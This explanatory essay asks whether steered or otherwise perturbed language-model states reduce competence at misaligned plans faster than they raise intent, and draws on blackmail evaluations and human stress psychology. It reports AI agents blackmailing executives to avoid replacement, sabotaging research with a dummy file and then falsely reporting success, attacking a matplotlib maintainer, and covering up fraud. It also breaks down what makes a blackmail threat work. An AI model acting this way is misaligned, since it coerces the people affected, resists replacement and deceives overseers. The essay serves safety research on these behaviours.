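# Whether Perturbed Internal States Degrade a Model's Capacity for Coherent Misaligned Strategy

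## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Companies run these models as agents that handle email, write code and act on a user's behalf. Safety researchers test whether an agent will do things its developers or users would forbid. How a model behaves in these tests depends partly on its internal state, which researchers can shift on purpose and which hostile prompts or further training can also shift. Some of the resulting states produce text and choices that resemble those of a desperate or enraged person.

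An enraged person often wants to do more harm but does it less effectively. The same may be true of models. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model found a secret it could use for blackmail. When the researchers pushed the model hard toward anger, it lost its leverage by sending the secret to the entire company.

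The internal states that make a model most willing to do harm may also make it too incompetent to succeed. Whether they do depends on which changes first as the perturbation gets stronger, competence or willingness. If competence collapses under a mild perturbation, before willingness has risen much, then an extreme state offers some protection. If willingness rises first, there is a range of perturbations over which the model is more inclined to do harm and still able to do it well.

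### How a model computes, and what steering changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, a design that passes these lists through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer takes in the current numbers, computes something from them, and adds its result to the total:

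h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computed

Some parts of a layer also copy information from one token's position to another's, so the numbers at the last word of a sentence reflect the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are set during training. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers at each position, fewer than larger models do.

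Because the residual stream is a running sum, anyone with access to the model's internals can add a term of their own. This is steering:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, v is a list of the same length (the steering vector), and α is a number that sets how much of v to add. The remaining layers process the result, h', exactly as they would have processed h. The weights do not change, and the model goes back to normal when the researcher stops adding v.

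Everything depends on finding a v that means something. The usual method is to run the model on two sets of text that differ in one respect, and subtract:

v = (average h on the first set) − (average h on the second set)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love-minus-hate vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector made from one pair is noisy because the two prompts also differ in accidental ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so most of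 what they shared cancelled out. The researchers made one vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea if the researchers added the vector, and brought up sugar and fat if they subtracted it.

The value of α means little by itself. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, needed coefficients about seven times larger on two Qwen models than on a Llama model to get comparable changes in behaviour. Activations differ in size between models and between layers of the same model. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. On this scale, a steering strength of 0.1 means that the added vector is one tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer, in any model.

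### Arousal, valence and four kinds of push

Psychologists often place emotions on two axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or intense it is, from calm to frantic. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* classes fear, anger and stress as unpleasant, high-arousal states. Sadness and fatigue are just as unpleasant but low in arousal, while excitement and serenity are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Desperation presumably belongs with fear and anger.

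Sun and colleagues looked for these two axes inside models. Using 211,225 texts labeled by emotion, they computed the average activations for each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral text, which gave them one vector per emotion. They then searched for the directions among those vectors that best matched ratings of valence and arousal. As a check, they projected 44,728 English words onto the two directions and compared the results with people's ratings. Valence matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 at the best layer, but arousal matched poorly, at 0.23. They suggest that this is because arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. Steering gave better evidence for the arousal direction, since adding it made the model's writing more intense and hardly changed how pleasant it was. Researchers can therefore measure and manipulate arousal in a model, though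 not as well as valence.

When researchers call a model desperate or angry, they mean a measurable pattern in its activations and the behaviour that goes with it. This leaves open whether the model feels anything. The Decoder reports that Anthropic makes the same reservation about its own emotion vectors, and Sun and colleagues say they borrow the psychologists' scheme "not as a claim about LLM phenomenology", meaning a language model's experience, if it has any.

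A perturbation is any push away from a model's normal internal state, and steering is one kind. Researchers can also add random noise, a vector with no particular meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, which helps to show whether an effect comes from the direction of the push or its size. Steering and noise both require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial product do not normally have.

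Prompting requires no such access, because a threatening or distressing message changes the activations when the model reads it. Sun and colleagues found that putting negative emotional phrases in front of requests moved the activations toward the unpleasant end of valence but the calm end of arousal. A prompt that would agitate a human reader may therefore not put the model into anything like an agitated state.

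Finally, further training changes the model's weights. The same text then always produces different activations than it did before the training, and the shift lasts until someone trains the model again.

### The blackmail test

Many of the experiments on intent and emotion use one scenario, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. The model works as an email assistant inside a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an extramarital affair. Nobody instructs it to use the affair, and the researchers watch what it does.

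*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test of 16 models from several developers, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between failure and harm, and they noted that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone, but they are more useful for comparing the same model in normal and perturbed states.

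Newer models mostly pass this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. In one of the experiments behind that change, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to the post, a model can also learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. Training on prompts very close to the test lowered the blackmail rate considerably but did not improve behaviour on a broader assessment that the training did not cover.

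Other forms of the problem persist. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that recent models sabotaged research and helped cover up fraud in simulations. They also describe a real-world case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

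### What a working blackmail requires

A model that decides on blackmail still has to bring it off. The plan has five parts, and each can fail separately.

1. Notice the leverage. The model has to connect two facts: this person is behind the replacement, and this person is having an affair.
2. Keep it secret. The affair is worth something only while the people who would care do not know about it.
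3. Make a conditional threat. The message has to tie exposure to a demand, so that the executive knows what to do to prevent it.
4. Keep the threat credible. The executive must believe that the secret will come out after a refusal and will stay hidden after an agreement.
5. Follow through. After a refusal the model has to act before the shutdown, and after an agreement it has to stay quiet.

A little arithmetic shows how the parts hang together. Suppose exposure would cost the executive D, and giving in would cost C. Let p be the chance of exposure if the executive refuses, and q the chance if the executive gives in. Giving in makes sense only if

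(p − q) × D > C

The threat works by raising p, and the promise of silence works by lowering q. An email to the whole company sets both to 1, so the left side drops to zero and the executive no longer has any reason to call off the replacement. The agent in the matplotlib case had the same difficulty. Once its attack was public, it could bargain only with a retraction or the prospect of more attacks. Before any disclosure, a blackmailer's fury makes the threat easy to believe but the promise hard to believe.

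The executive still suffers D in full, though. The company-wide email fails as coercion but succeeds completely in doing harm. It would not be incompetent if the aim had been revenge, because calling a plan bungled always assumes something about its purpose.

### Intent, competence and coherence

Misaligned intent is a model's measured tendency to choose an action that its developers or users would forbid. Like the emotion words, it describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. Strategic competence is the ability to carry out a plan successfully, which includes timing it well, concealing it and preserving leverage.

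The blackmail rate mainly measures intent, and does so somewhat imprecisely. The automated scoring looked for threatening words and checked the email addresses. It could not show whether a real executive would have given in, or what the model would have done when the deadline passed. In runs without blackmail, the model may have accepted its replacement, missed the significance of the affair, or told everyone about it. The rate does not distinguish these cases, so a lower rate under a strong perturbation does not by itself show that the model has become less hostile.

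Lynch and colleagues face a version of this problem when they ask whether a model made an ordinary mistake or knowingly acted against its operator. They look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which they treat cautiously) and how small changes to the scenario altered its behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly acted knowingly. It had objected to a simulated experiment it was running, and reasoned that cancelling the job would only alert the team. Instead, it planted a file of zeros in the right format, so that the job would run normally and achieve nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the substitution when the project lead asked pointed questions.

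Until those questions, Gemini's actions show strategic coherence, meaning that they keep serving one goal. This literature also uses "coherence" in other senses, which are easy to confuse. Textual coherence is whether the output is readable and on topic. Strong steering can destroy it, and Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the writing visibly worse.

Preference coherence is whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, and researchers can count how often these cycles occur. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that they become rarer as models grow. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found that cycles also become rarer as capability increases, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions, though the trend was weaker without the models that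 tended to pick an option because of its position. These tests present isolated pairs of options, so they don't measure whether a model can follow a strategy over time, such as keeping a secret because it will need it later.

A model can have textual and preference coherence and still lack strategic coherence. The company-wide email could be in faultless English, with the names and dates correct, and come from a model that in every paired comparison prefers staying in service to being replaced. By sending it, the model would still have given away the one thing that might have kept it running. A strategy can also work when the text is flawed, as a ransom note full of spelling mistakes does if the family believes it.

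## How to compare the loss of competence with the rise in intent

Let s be the strength of a perturbation, with s = 0 for the model's normal state. I(s) is the chance that the model attempts a harmful plan at that strength, and C(s) is the chance that an attempt works. The chance that a run ends in a harmful plan that works, which we can call strategic success, is the product of the two:

S(s) = I(s) × C(s)

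C counts only the runs in which the model made an attempt, so the product is exact whether or not intent and competence are independent.

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) measured something close to both quantities. Five models played text games modified to reward behaviours such as deception or sabotage, and the paper recorded separately whether a model attempted the behaviour, carried it out and got the intended result. The models attempted deception in 55% of episodes and tried to exploit a loophole in 30%. Exploitation usually worked when tried, but many deceptions failed partway, apparently because the models struggled to keep a false story going over several rounds. Blackmail probably resembles deception in this respect, since the blackmailer has to keep a secret and sustain a threat.

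Models can also have similar competence but differ in intent. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal tasks, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed their actions almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm.

An attempt can fail for reasons outside the model, too. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave Llama 3.1 a tool for making bank transfers and a rule against sending more than $1,000 at a time. Software blocked forbidden transfers in one version of the test and allowed them in the other. On requests that needed some arithmetic, the model tried to break the rule in 82% of runs with blocking and completed a violation in 41% of runs without it. Dividing the second rate by the first puts C at about a half, so counting only completed transfers would miss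 about half the attempts. This estimate is rough because the rates come from separate runs.

### When strategic success falls

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln S = ln I + ln C. Differentiating with respect to s gives

S′/S = I′/I + C′/C

where a prime stands for the rate of change as the perturbation gets stronger. Each term is therefore a proportional change. If intent is rising and competence is falling, strategic success falls only when

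−C′/C > I′/I

Strategic success falls only if competence shrinks by a larger factor than intent grows. Comparing the changes in percentage points is misleading. Suppose a perturbation raises intent from 2% to 6% and cuts competence from 90% to 45%. Competence fell by 45 points and intent rose by only four, but strategic success rose from 1.8% to 2.7%. Because intent tripled, competence would have had to fall below 30%, a third of its original value, for strategic success to decline.

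The comparison depends heavily on how often the model misbehaves before it is perturbed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs in the original test, so its intent could grow by a factor of 1.04 at most, and nearly any loss of competence would have lowered its success rate. Intent can grow by a much larger factor in a recent model that almost never blackmails. If a perturbation raised its intent from 0.1% to 10%, competence would have to fall by more than 99% to bring its success rate below the starting level. Relative to a model's normal behaviour, then, lost competence offers the least protection in the models that behave best.

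Since I cannot exceed 1, S cannot exceed C. Once C(s) drops below S(0), the perturbed model therefore succeeds less often than the normal one, however hostile it has become. But if S(0) is close to zero, C(s) drops below it only when the perturbation destroys nearly all of the model's competence.

### Failed attempts and accidents

Strategic success leaves out the damage that bungled plans do. Let L1 be the loss from a plan that works and L2 the loss from an attempt that fails. Expected harm per run is

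H = I × [C × L1 + (1 − C) × L2]

The bracketed term is the average harm of an attempt. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same structure for questions about chemical and biological hazards, pairing how often a model complies with how severe its answers are when it does. Among twelve commercial models, those that best resisted manipulation gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. We therefore cannot judge risk from the severity of a model's answers without also knowing how often it complies.

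The numbers in the following example are invented, with L1 = 100 and L2 = 40.

| Perturbation | I | C | Strategic success (I × C) | Average harm of an attempt | Expected harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 88 | 17.6 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 82 | 41 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 46 | 36.8 |

The moderate perturbation is the worst on both measures. The strong perturbation halves strategic success compared with the normal state but doubles expected harm, because the model makes four times as many attempts and each does about half as much damage.

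This result depends on L2, the harm from a failed attempt. With the other numbers unchanged, the strong perturbation would reduce expected harm if L2 were below about 12. Some failures do that little harm, such as a threat that the model never sends, but the company-wide email does more. For the executive alone, L2 may even exceed L1, since the threat works only if giving in would harm the executive less than exposure. L1 is larger only if it includes the harm a model might go on to do after escaping replacement. Where L2 is larger, losing competence makes each attempt more harmful.

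Agents also do harm without attempting any. If A is the chance of a harmful accident in a run with no attempt, and L3 is its average cost, the total gains a further term:

H(total) = H + (1 − I) × A × L3

A is not small even for unperturbed models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found that every model it tested made at least one kind of harmful mistake. The most common was falsely claiming to have made a change, which happened in 290 of the 918 runs with a violation. Such a claim would leave a customer or colleague believing that the work was done. A perturbation that leaves a model unable to plan blackmail presumably makes these mistakes more frequent.

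### What an experiment has to report

To estimate these quantities, an experiment needs results at several perturbation strengths, a coherence score separate from the misconduct score, matched random controls, a measure of how competent the model's attempts at misconduct are, and enough runs.

The comparison needs more than two perturbation strengths. In the invented example, a researcher who tested only the normal state and the strong perturbation would report that strategic success had halved, and would miss that it more than doubled in between. Real dose-response curves, which plot an outcome against perturbation strength, can also rise and then fall. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models toward concepts such as Paris, and the effect rose to a peak, then declined as stronger steering degraded the output. *Behavioral Steering in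 a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a different shape when steering a model's eagerness to use tools. Intermediate strengths made the model's performance worse, but higher ones pushed it into a new and stable pattern of behaviour. A curve that is falling at the last strength tested may therefore rise again at higher strengths.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that testing only one steering strength can be misleading. It compares the effect of the same steering in ordinary chat and in an agent with tools. In all five cases that could be scored, the agent setting amplified the effect at one strength and weakened it at another. Pinto's protocol requires at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range. The strengths should also be in relative units, as Raj's are.

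In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took a steering vector from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, added it to Qwen3.5-27B and sent the model harmful requests. They measured the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent. This share was 0.32% at a steering strength of 1, rose to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as a return to safe behaviour. At a strength of 5, average coherence had dropped from 94 to 4 on a 100-point scale, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

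A misconduct rate of zero gives no information about a model's intent when its output is gibberish, because a model in that state would score zero on any task that requires sentences, even a harmless one like booking a meeting room. The zero also doesn't predict what happens under a weaker intervention. Cao and colleagues found their highest misconduct rate at half the strength that produced the zero rate. In a blackmail experiment on the open model Gemma 3 12B, one intervention also cut the blackmail rate to zero by reducing every output to gibberish.

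Reporting coherence and misconduct as two separate percentages does not solve the problem. Suppose that 60% of runs are coherent and that a grader marks 50% as harmful. At most 40% of runs are incoherent, so at least 10% must be both coherent and harmful. At most 50% can be both, since only 50% are harmful at all. In general, if the two shares are a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share that is both ≤ min(a, b)

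The harmful share of the coherent runs could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overlap of 30% of all runs, but this assumes that coherence and harm are unrelated, which is seldom true. A grader that searches for threatening words may flag a garbled threat, while a grader that looks for a workable plan will pass it as harmless. The researchers have to score each run for both properties and count the runs that have both.

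Researchers should report runs that are both coherent and misaligned as a share of all runs and as a share of coherent runs, because the two shares can move in opposite directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, steered Qwen2.5-14B along directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. As the steering strength rose to 0.30 on Nadaf's scale, the share of all answers that were coherent and misaligned grew to 45.4%. At 0.50 it was about 5%, because only about 5% of answers were still coherent, though 87% of those were misaligned. The model produced less coherent misconduct overall at the higher strength, but the answers that remained coherent were more often misaligned.

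Readers who have the counts can calculate misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers or of all answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones, or 5.88%, for one fine-tuned model. The model produced 1,200 answers in all, so the share of all answers was 4.5%. *Genesis Steering* (2026) similarly tabulates the rate of the target behaviour, with a standard error, and the shares of degenerate and off-topic output at each listed strength.

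As a control, Nadaf ran a random vector of the same length at every strength. At 0.50 it left 87% of answers coherent, while the reckless-speaker directions left about 5%, so the collapse at that strength was mostly due to the direction. At 0.75 neither left any coherent answers, and any push of that size might have done the same. However, Nadaf used only one random vector, and random directions can differ in how much they damage the output. Pinto asks for at least five random controls.

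Competence is hard to measure because C depends on which attempts the model makes. A calm model may try blackmail only when the leverage is obvious, while a desperate one may also try it in hopeless situations. C would then fall even if the model had lost none of its skill. The product I × C would still be correct, but the fall in C would be wrongly attributed to lost skill. One remedy is to give the model comparable tasks that it has no reason to refuse. *AgentHarm* (2024) did this with prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on harmless ones. Comparable harmless tasks also help when a model attempts too few harmful ones to measure its competence. Gu and colleagues, for example, left Claude out of the models they tested because of its refusals.

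A confused model can also appear to have misaligned intent. In one of Gu and colleagues' games, a model misread the rules and wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, so it began recruiting partners. Perturbed models are likely to make more mistakes like this, so the grader has to check what the model understood before counting its behavior as a misaligned attempt.

The number of runs matters most when rates are near zero. The usual standard error of a rate p over N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that this is zero when p is 0 or 1, which wrongly suggests that the rate is known exactly. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. The 95% Wilson interval extends to 16% for zero blackmails in 20 runs and to 3.7% for zero in 100.

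Measuring C takes even more runs than measuring I, because only runs with an attempt count toward C. In the invented example, 100 runs in the normal state would produce about 20 attempts. If 16 of them succeeded, the interval for C would be 0.58 to 0.92, which is too wide to distinguish 0.8 in the normal state from 0.7 under moderate perturbation. Distinguishing them reliably takes nearly 300 attempts at each perturbation strength, or about 1,450 runs in the normal state.

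More runs do not help if the grader or the testing session differs between conditions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an automated grader that flagged about twice as many lethal choices as it should have, and the excess varied between conditions. In the same project, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two conditions shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both together.

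## Arousal, performance and wrongdoing in people

The idea that an agitated agent will bungle its plans comes from experience with people. Introductory psychology books often draw the relationship between arousal and performance as an upside-down U. Performance improves as people go from drowsy to alert, peaks, and then declines as they become frenzied. If people followed that curve on every task, and if it fell steeply enough, enraged or desperate people would mostly fail at what they set out to do. The curve is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, but their experiment gave a more complicated result.

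### The mice of 1908

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained forty mice to tell a white box from a black one. The experimenters kept changing which side was white. If a mouse chose white, it could walk through to its nest. If it started into the black box, the experimenter pressed a key that gave it an electric shock through wires in the floor. Each mouse took ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without an error, and its score was the number of tests it had needed before the errors stopped.

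The two researchers expected stronger shocks to teach faster, up to the point of injury, but in their first experiments a medium shock worked better than a weak or a strong one. To save time, they then made the boxes easier to tell apart, and the strongest shock worked best. They guessed that the task's difficulty explained the different results, and tested this by making the boxes very hard to tell apart.

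Yerkes and Dodson measured the shocks in their own units. A shock much below 135 was too weak to be worth using, and one of about 500 was decidedly unpleasant to the experimenters themselves.

| Telling the boxes apart | Mice per shock strength | Average tests needed | Best strength tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 82.5 at 135 units, 65 at 195, 50 at 255, 55 at 375, 42.5 at 420 | 420 |
| Medium | 4 | More than 187 at about 125 units, 80 at about 300, 155 at about 500 | About 300 |
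| Hard | 2 | Fewest at 195 units, more at 135, 255 and 375 | 195 |

The harder the boxes were to tell apart, the weaker the shock at which mice learned fastest. In the easy version, mice learned faster as the shock got stronger, except for a small reversal at 375 units that Yerkes and Dodson attributed to the small number of mice.

The easy and medium versions are hard to compare at strong shocks, though, because no mouse in the easy version received more than 420 units, and the shock that slowed learning in the medium version was about 500. Stronger shocks might have slowed learning in the easy version too, and Yerkes and Dodson called their conclusion about it tentative. The easy and hard versions make a fairer comparison because both included 195 and 375 units. The higher shock sped up learning in the easy version and slowed it in the hard one, but only two mice learned the hard version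 at each strength. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, a later review, points out the tiny groups and the lack of statistical analysis, though it also lists replications in cats, rats and people.

Mice given strong shocks could still do the task, and in the medium-difficulty version they made fewer errors from the start than mice given weak shocks. They chose just as quickly but less carefully, and occasional errors kept them from completing thirty perfect tests in a row. Such carelessness would do the most damage to a plan that a single mistake can ruin, such as one that depends on secrecy.

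Nobody measured the animals' arousal, either. A mouse received a shock only when it made an error, so a mouse that had mastered the task received none. The experiment therefore shows how the strength of a punishment affects learning, but it provides little evidence about how an agitated animal uses a skill it already has, which is the closer parallel to perturbing a trained language model.

### How a result about shocks became a law of arousal

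According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), psychologists mostly ignored the mouse experiments for decades. In the 1950s P. L. Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water and found the same pattern: the most stressed rats learned fastest when the discrimination was easy, and moderately stressed rats did best when it was hard. Around the same time Donald Hebb and other leading psychologists argued, without mentioning the mouse experiments, that performance always falls at high arousal. Hebb drew this as a single upside-down U. From the 1960s on, other researchers began calling Hebb's curve the Yerkes-Dodson law, although it left out task difficulty and used "arousal" in place of the strength of an electric shock.

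Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, had already traced how the law's meaning changed from 1908 onward, but the article did little to stop those changes. Teigen (2017) reported that it had been cited more than 200 times, and that the share of citations describing it correctly kept falling. *From law to folklore* found inadequate evidence for the version of the law that managers learn. It also considered how much a simple graph contributed to the law's popularity.

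The single curve is also very hard to refute. As The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson* explains, a researcher who finds that stress hurts performance can say the subjects were past the peak, and one who finds no effect can say they were at it. Anyone who expects such a curve in a language model can explain away results in the same way, unless they test enough steering strengths to show both sides of the peak.

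Diamond and colleagues defend the original two-part result. They argue that if strong emotion always damaged thinking, people would not form vivid, lasting memories of assassinations and terrorist attacks. They concede that "difficulty" is subjective. This makes the two-part law also hard to test, because a researcher can call a task difficult after seeing stressed subjects fail at it.

The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook offered a way around this by proposing that strong emotion reduces the number of cues an animal or person uses. This helps on a task that depends on one cue, because it shuts out distractions, but hurts on a task that depends on many, because some of the lost cues were needed. Witnesses to an armed crime who focus on the weapon are a familiar example.

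Counting the cues a task requires is more objective than rating its difficulty, and researchers can do it before the experiment. Sending an insulting email requires attention to only one cue, the person who caused the offence. Blackmail requires attention to several, including who already knows the secret and when the deadline falls. On Easterbrook's theory, an enraged blackmailer should still find the right target but may forget who else is on the recipient list.

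### What acute stress does to thinking

Modern experiments mostly use stress, which researchers can induce in volunteers more easily than rage. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities behind planning and self-control. The analysis covers three of them: working memory (keeping information in mind and updating it), cognitive flexibility (switching between rules) and inhibition. It splits inhibition into cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) and response inhibition (holding back an action one is primed to take).

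The analysis expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the stressed and unstressed groups divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The last column below converts each effect into a percentile rank for the average stressed person, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. An effect of zero would put that person at the 50th percentile.

| Ability | Effect of stress (g) | Where the average stressed person ranks among unstressed people |
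|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 42nd percentile |
| Working memory, heavy load | −0.30 | 38th percentile |
| Working memory, lighter load | −0.05 | 48th percentile |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 38th percentile |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 42nd percentile |
| Holding back an action | +0.30 | 62nd percentile |

Stress hurt working memory when people had a lot to keep in mind and hardly affected it otherwise, which fits both the mouse results and Easterbrook's account. The figure for flexibility is less certain because it comes from only six studies with 280 people.

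These are small losses. Shields and colleagues estimated a larger effect, −0.52, for the most carefully controlled studies with a heavy memory load, which corresponds to the 30th percentile. Even that leaves most people able to do most of what they could do before. If 80% of calm people complete a task, and we again assume a bell curve, a loss of 0.3 would leave 71% completing it, and a loss of 0.52 would leave 63%. By the rule for strategic success, a stressed person's willingness to attempt a harmful plan would only have to grow by a factor of 1.13 to cancel the first loss, or 1.28 to cancel the second.

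More severe stress impaired working memory more. But ethics committees limit what researchers may do to volunteers, and most of these studies used stressors like a mock job interview or holding a hand in ice water. The most severe category included an hour as a mock prisoner of war. The analysis therefore provides a good deal of evidence about moderate stress but very little about blind rage, where any collapse of competence would presumably occur.

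The finding that stress improves people's ability to hold back an action conflicts with the popular picture of a stressed person lashing out, and it is the most disputed of the results. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized many of the inhibition tasks and that their conclusion might therefore be misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories came from previous research and that the literature did not strongly support Dang's alternative. The dispute has little bearing on the working memory result.

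The effect of acute stress on working memory also depends on timing. *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023), a systematic review, describes a wide range of results, including no effect. *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* (Geissler, Frings and Domes, 2025) reports that working memory suffers mainly in the first ten minutes after a stressful event and again after about twenty-five minutes. Between those periods, a stressed person may therefore think almost normally.

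A common explanation for these effects is that stress releases the hormone cortisol, which disrupts the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports every executive function. But a comparison by Shields and colleagues suggests that cortisol is not the whole explanation. Cortisol pills raise the hormone several times more than a stressful experience does, yet across all the executive tasks the pills had no overall effect (g = 0.03), while stress impaired performance (g = −0.15). Reproducing one part of a stressed state evidently does not reproduce the state's effects, so steering a model along a single "desperation" vector may not make it fail the way desperate people do.

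Geissler and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift from executive to automated behaviour. People can still carry out practised routines, but they get worse at improvising. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets did better on a simple sequencing task after a parachute jump, though having done the task before may explain part of the gain. What counts as a routine depends on the person. A first-time fraudster has to think about every lie, whereas a practised one may have told the same lies so often that stress hardly matters.

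High stakes can also make skilled people worse at something they have practiced for years. Cohen-Zada and colleagues analyzed professional tennis and found that men consistently played worse under pressure when a lot of money was at stake, while the results for women were mixed.

### Strategic reasoning under stress and anger

Laboratory tests of memory for numbers measure only indirectly how well people can outwit an opponent. Several groups have tested this more directly with a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize.

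If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to think that far picks 22, and someone who expects that picks about 15. This reasoning, continued forever, leads to 0, the only number everyone can choose without anyone gaining by switching. Real players rarely go that far, so choosing 0 usually loses. To win, a player has to think exactly one step further than the others, which requires a good guess about how they reason. A blackmailer faces a similar problem in predicting whether the victim will pay, call the police or confess.

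*Stress and strategic decision-making in the beauty contest game* (Leder, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2013) found that stressed players chose higher numbers, which suggests shallower reasoning, and that the rise in cortisol accounted for the effect. The same researchers then ran the game outside the laboratory in *Exploring the underpinnings of impaired strategic decision-making under stress* (2015). Students waiting for an exam reasoned less strategically and understood the game less well than students waiting for an ordinary class. The students were not randomly assigned, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

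The 2013 result is also weaker than it looks. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) note in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* that it came from 60 men, and that the difference was significant only in the fourth round and only after the original researchers had dropped six men whose cortisol had not risen.

Veszteg and colleagues ran a larger test with 192 students in Tokyo. About half of them gave a two-minute speech for a mock job interview in front of cameras and two stony-faced people in lab coats. They then had to keep subtracting 17 from a four-digit number aloud, starting over after every mistake. The others read quietly. In the beauty contest, which they played once, the stressed students chose 34.2 on average and the calm ones 37.5, so the stressed group was slightly more strategic. They also scored slightly higher on three trick questions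 that test whether people stop to reflect. Neither difference was significant. From the size of the gap and the number of players, we calculate a rough 95% interval for the effect in the beauty contest, ranging from an impairment of a tenth of a standard deviation to an improvement of almost half of one. The experiment is therefore evidence against a substantial impairment, at least in a single round after moderate stress. Stress could still make people slower to learn from an opponent's moves, which would fit the fact that the effect appeared late in the 2013 study.

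Anger may be worse than stress. Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos (2023), in *Anger impairs strategic behavior*, had students spend ten minutes recalling and writing about events that had made them angry, while a control group wrote about their day and their usual evenings. Groups of three then played ten rounds of the beauty contest, this time aiming for 70% of the average. The researchers compared each choice with the number that would have hit the target exactly given what the other two players chose. If those two chose a and b, the number g has to satisfy

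g = 0.7 × (g + a + b) / 3

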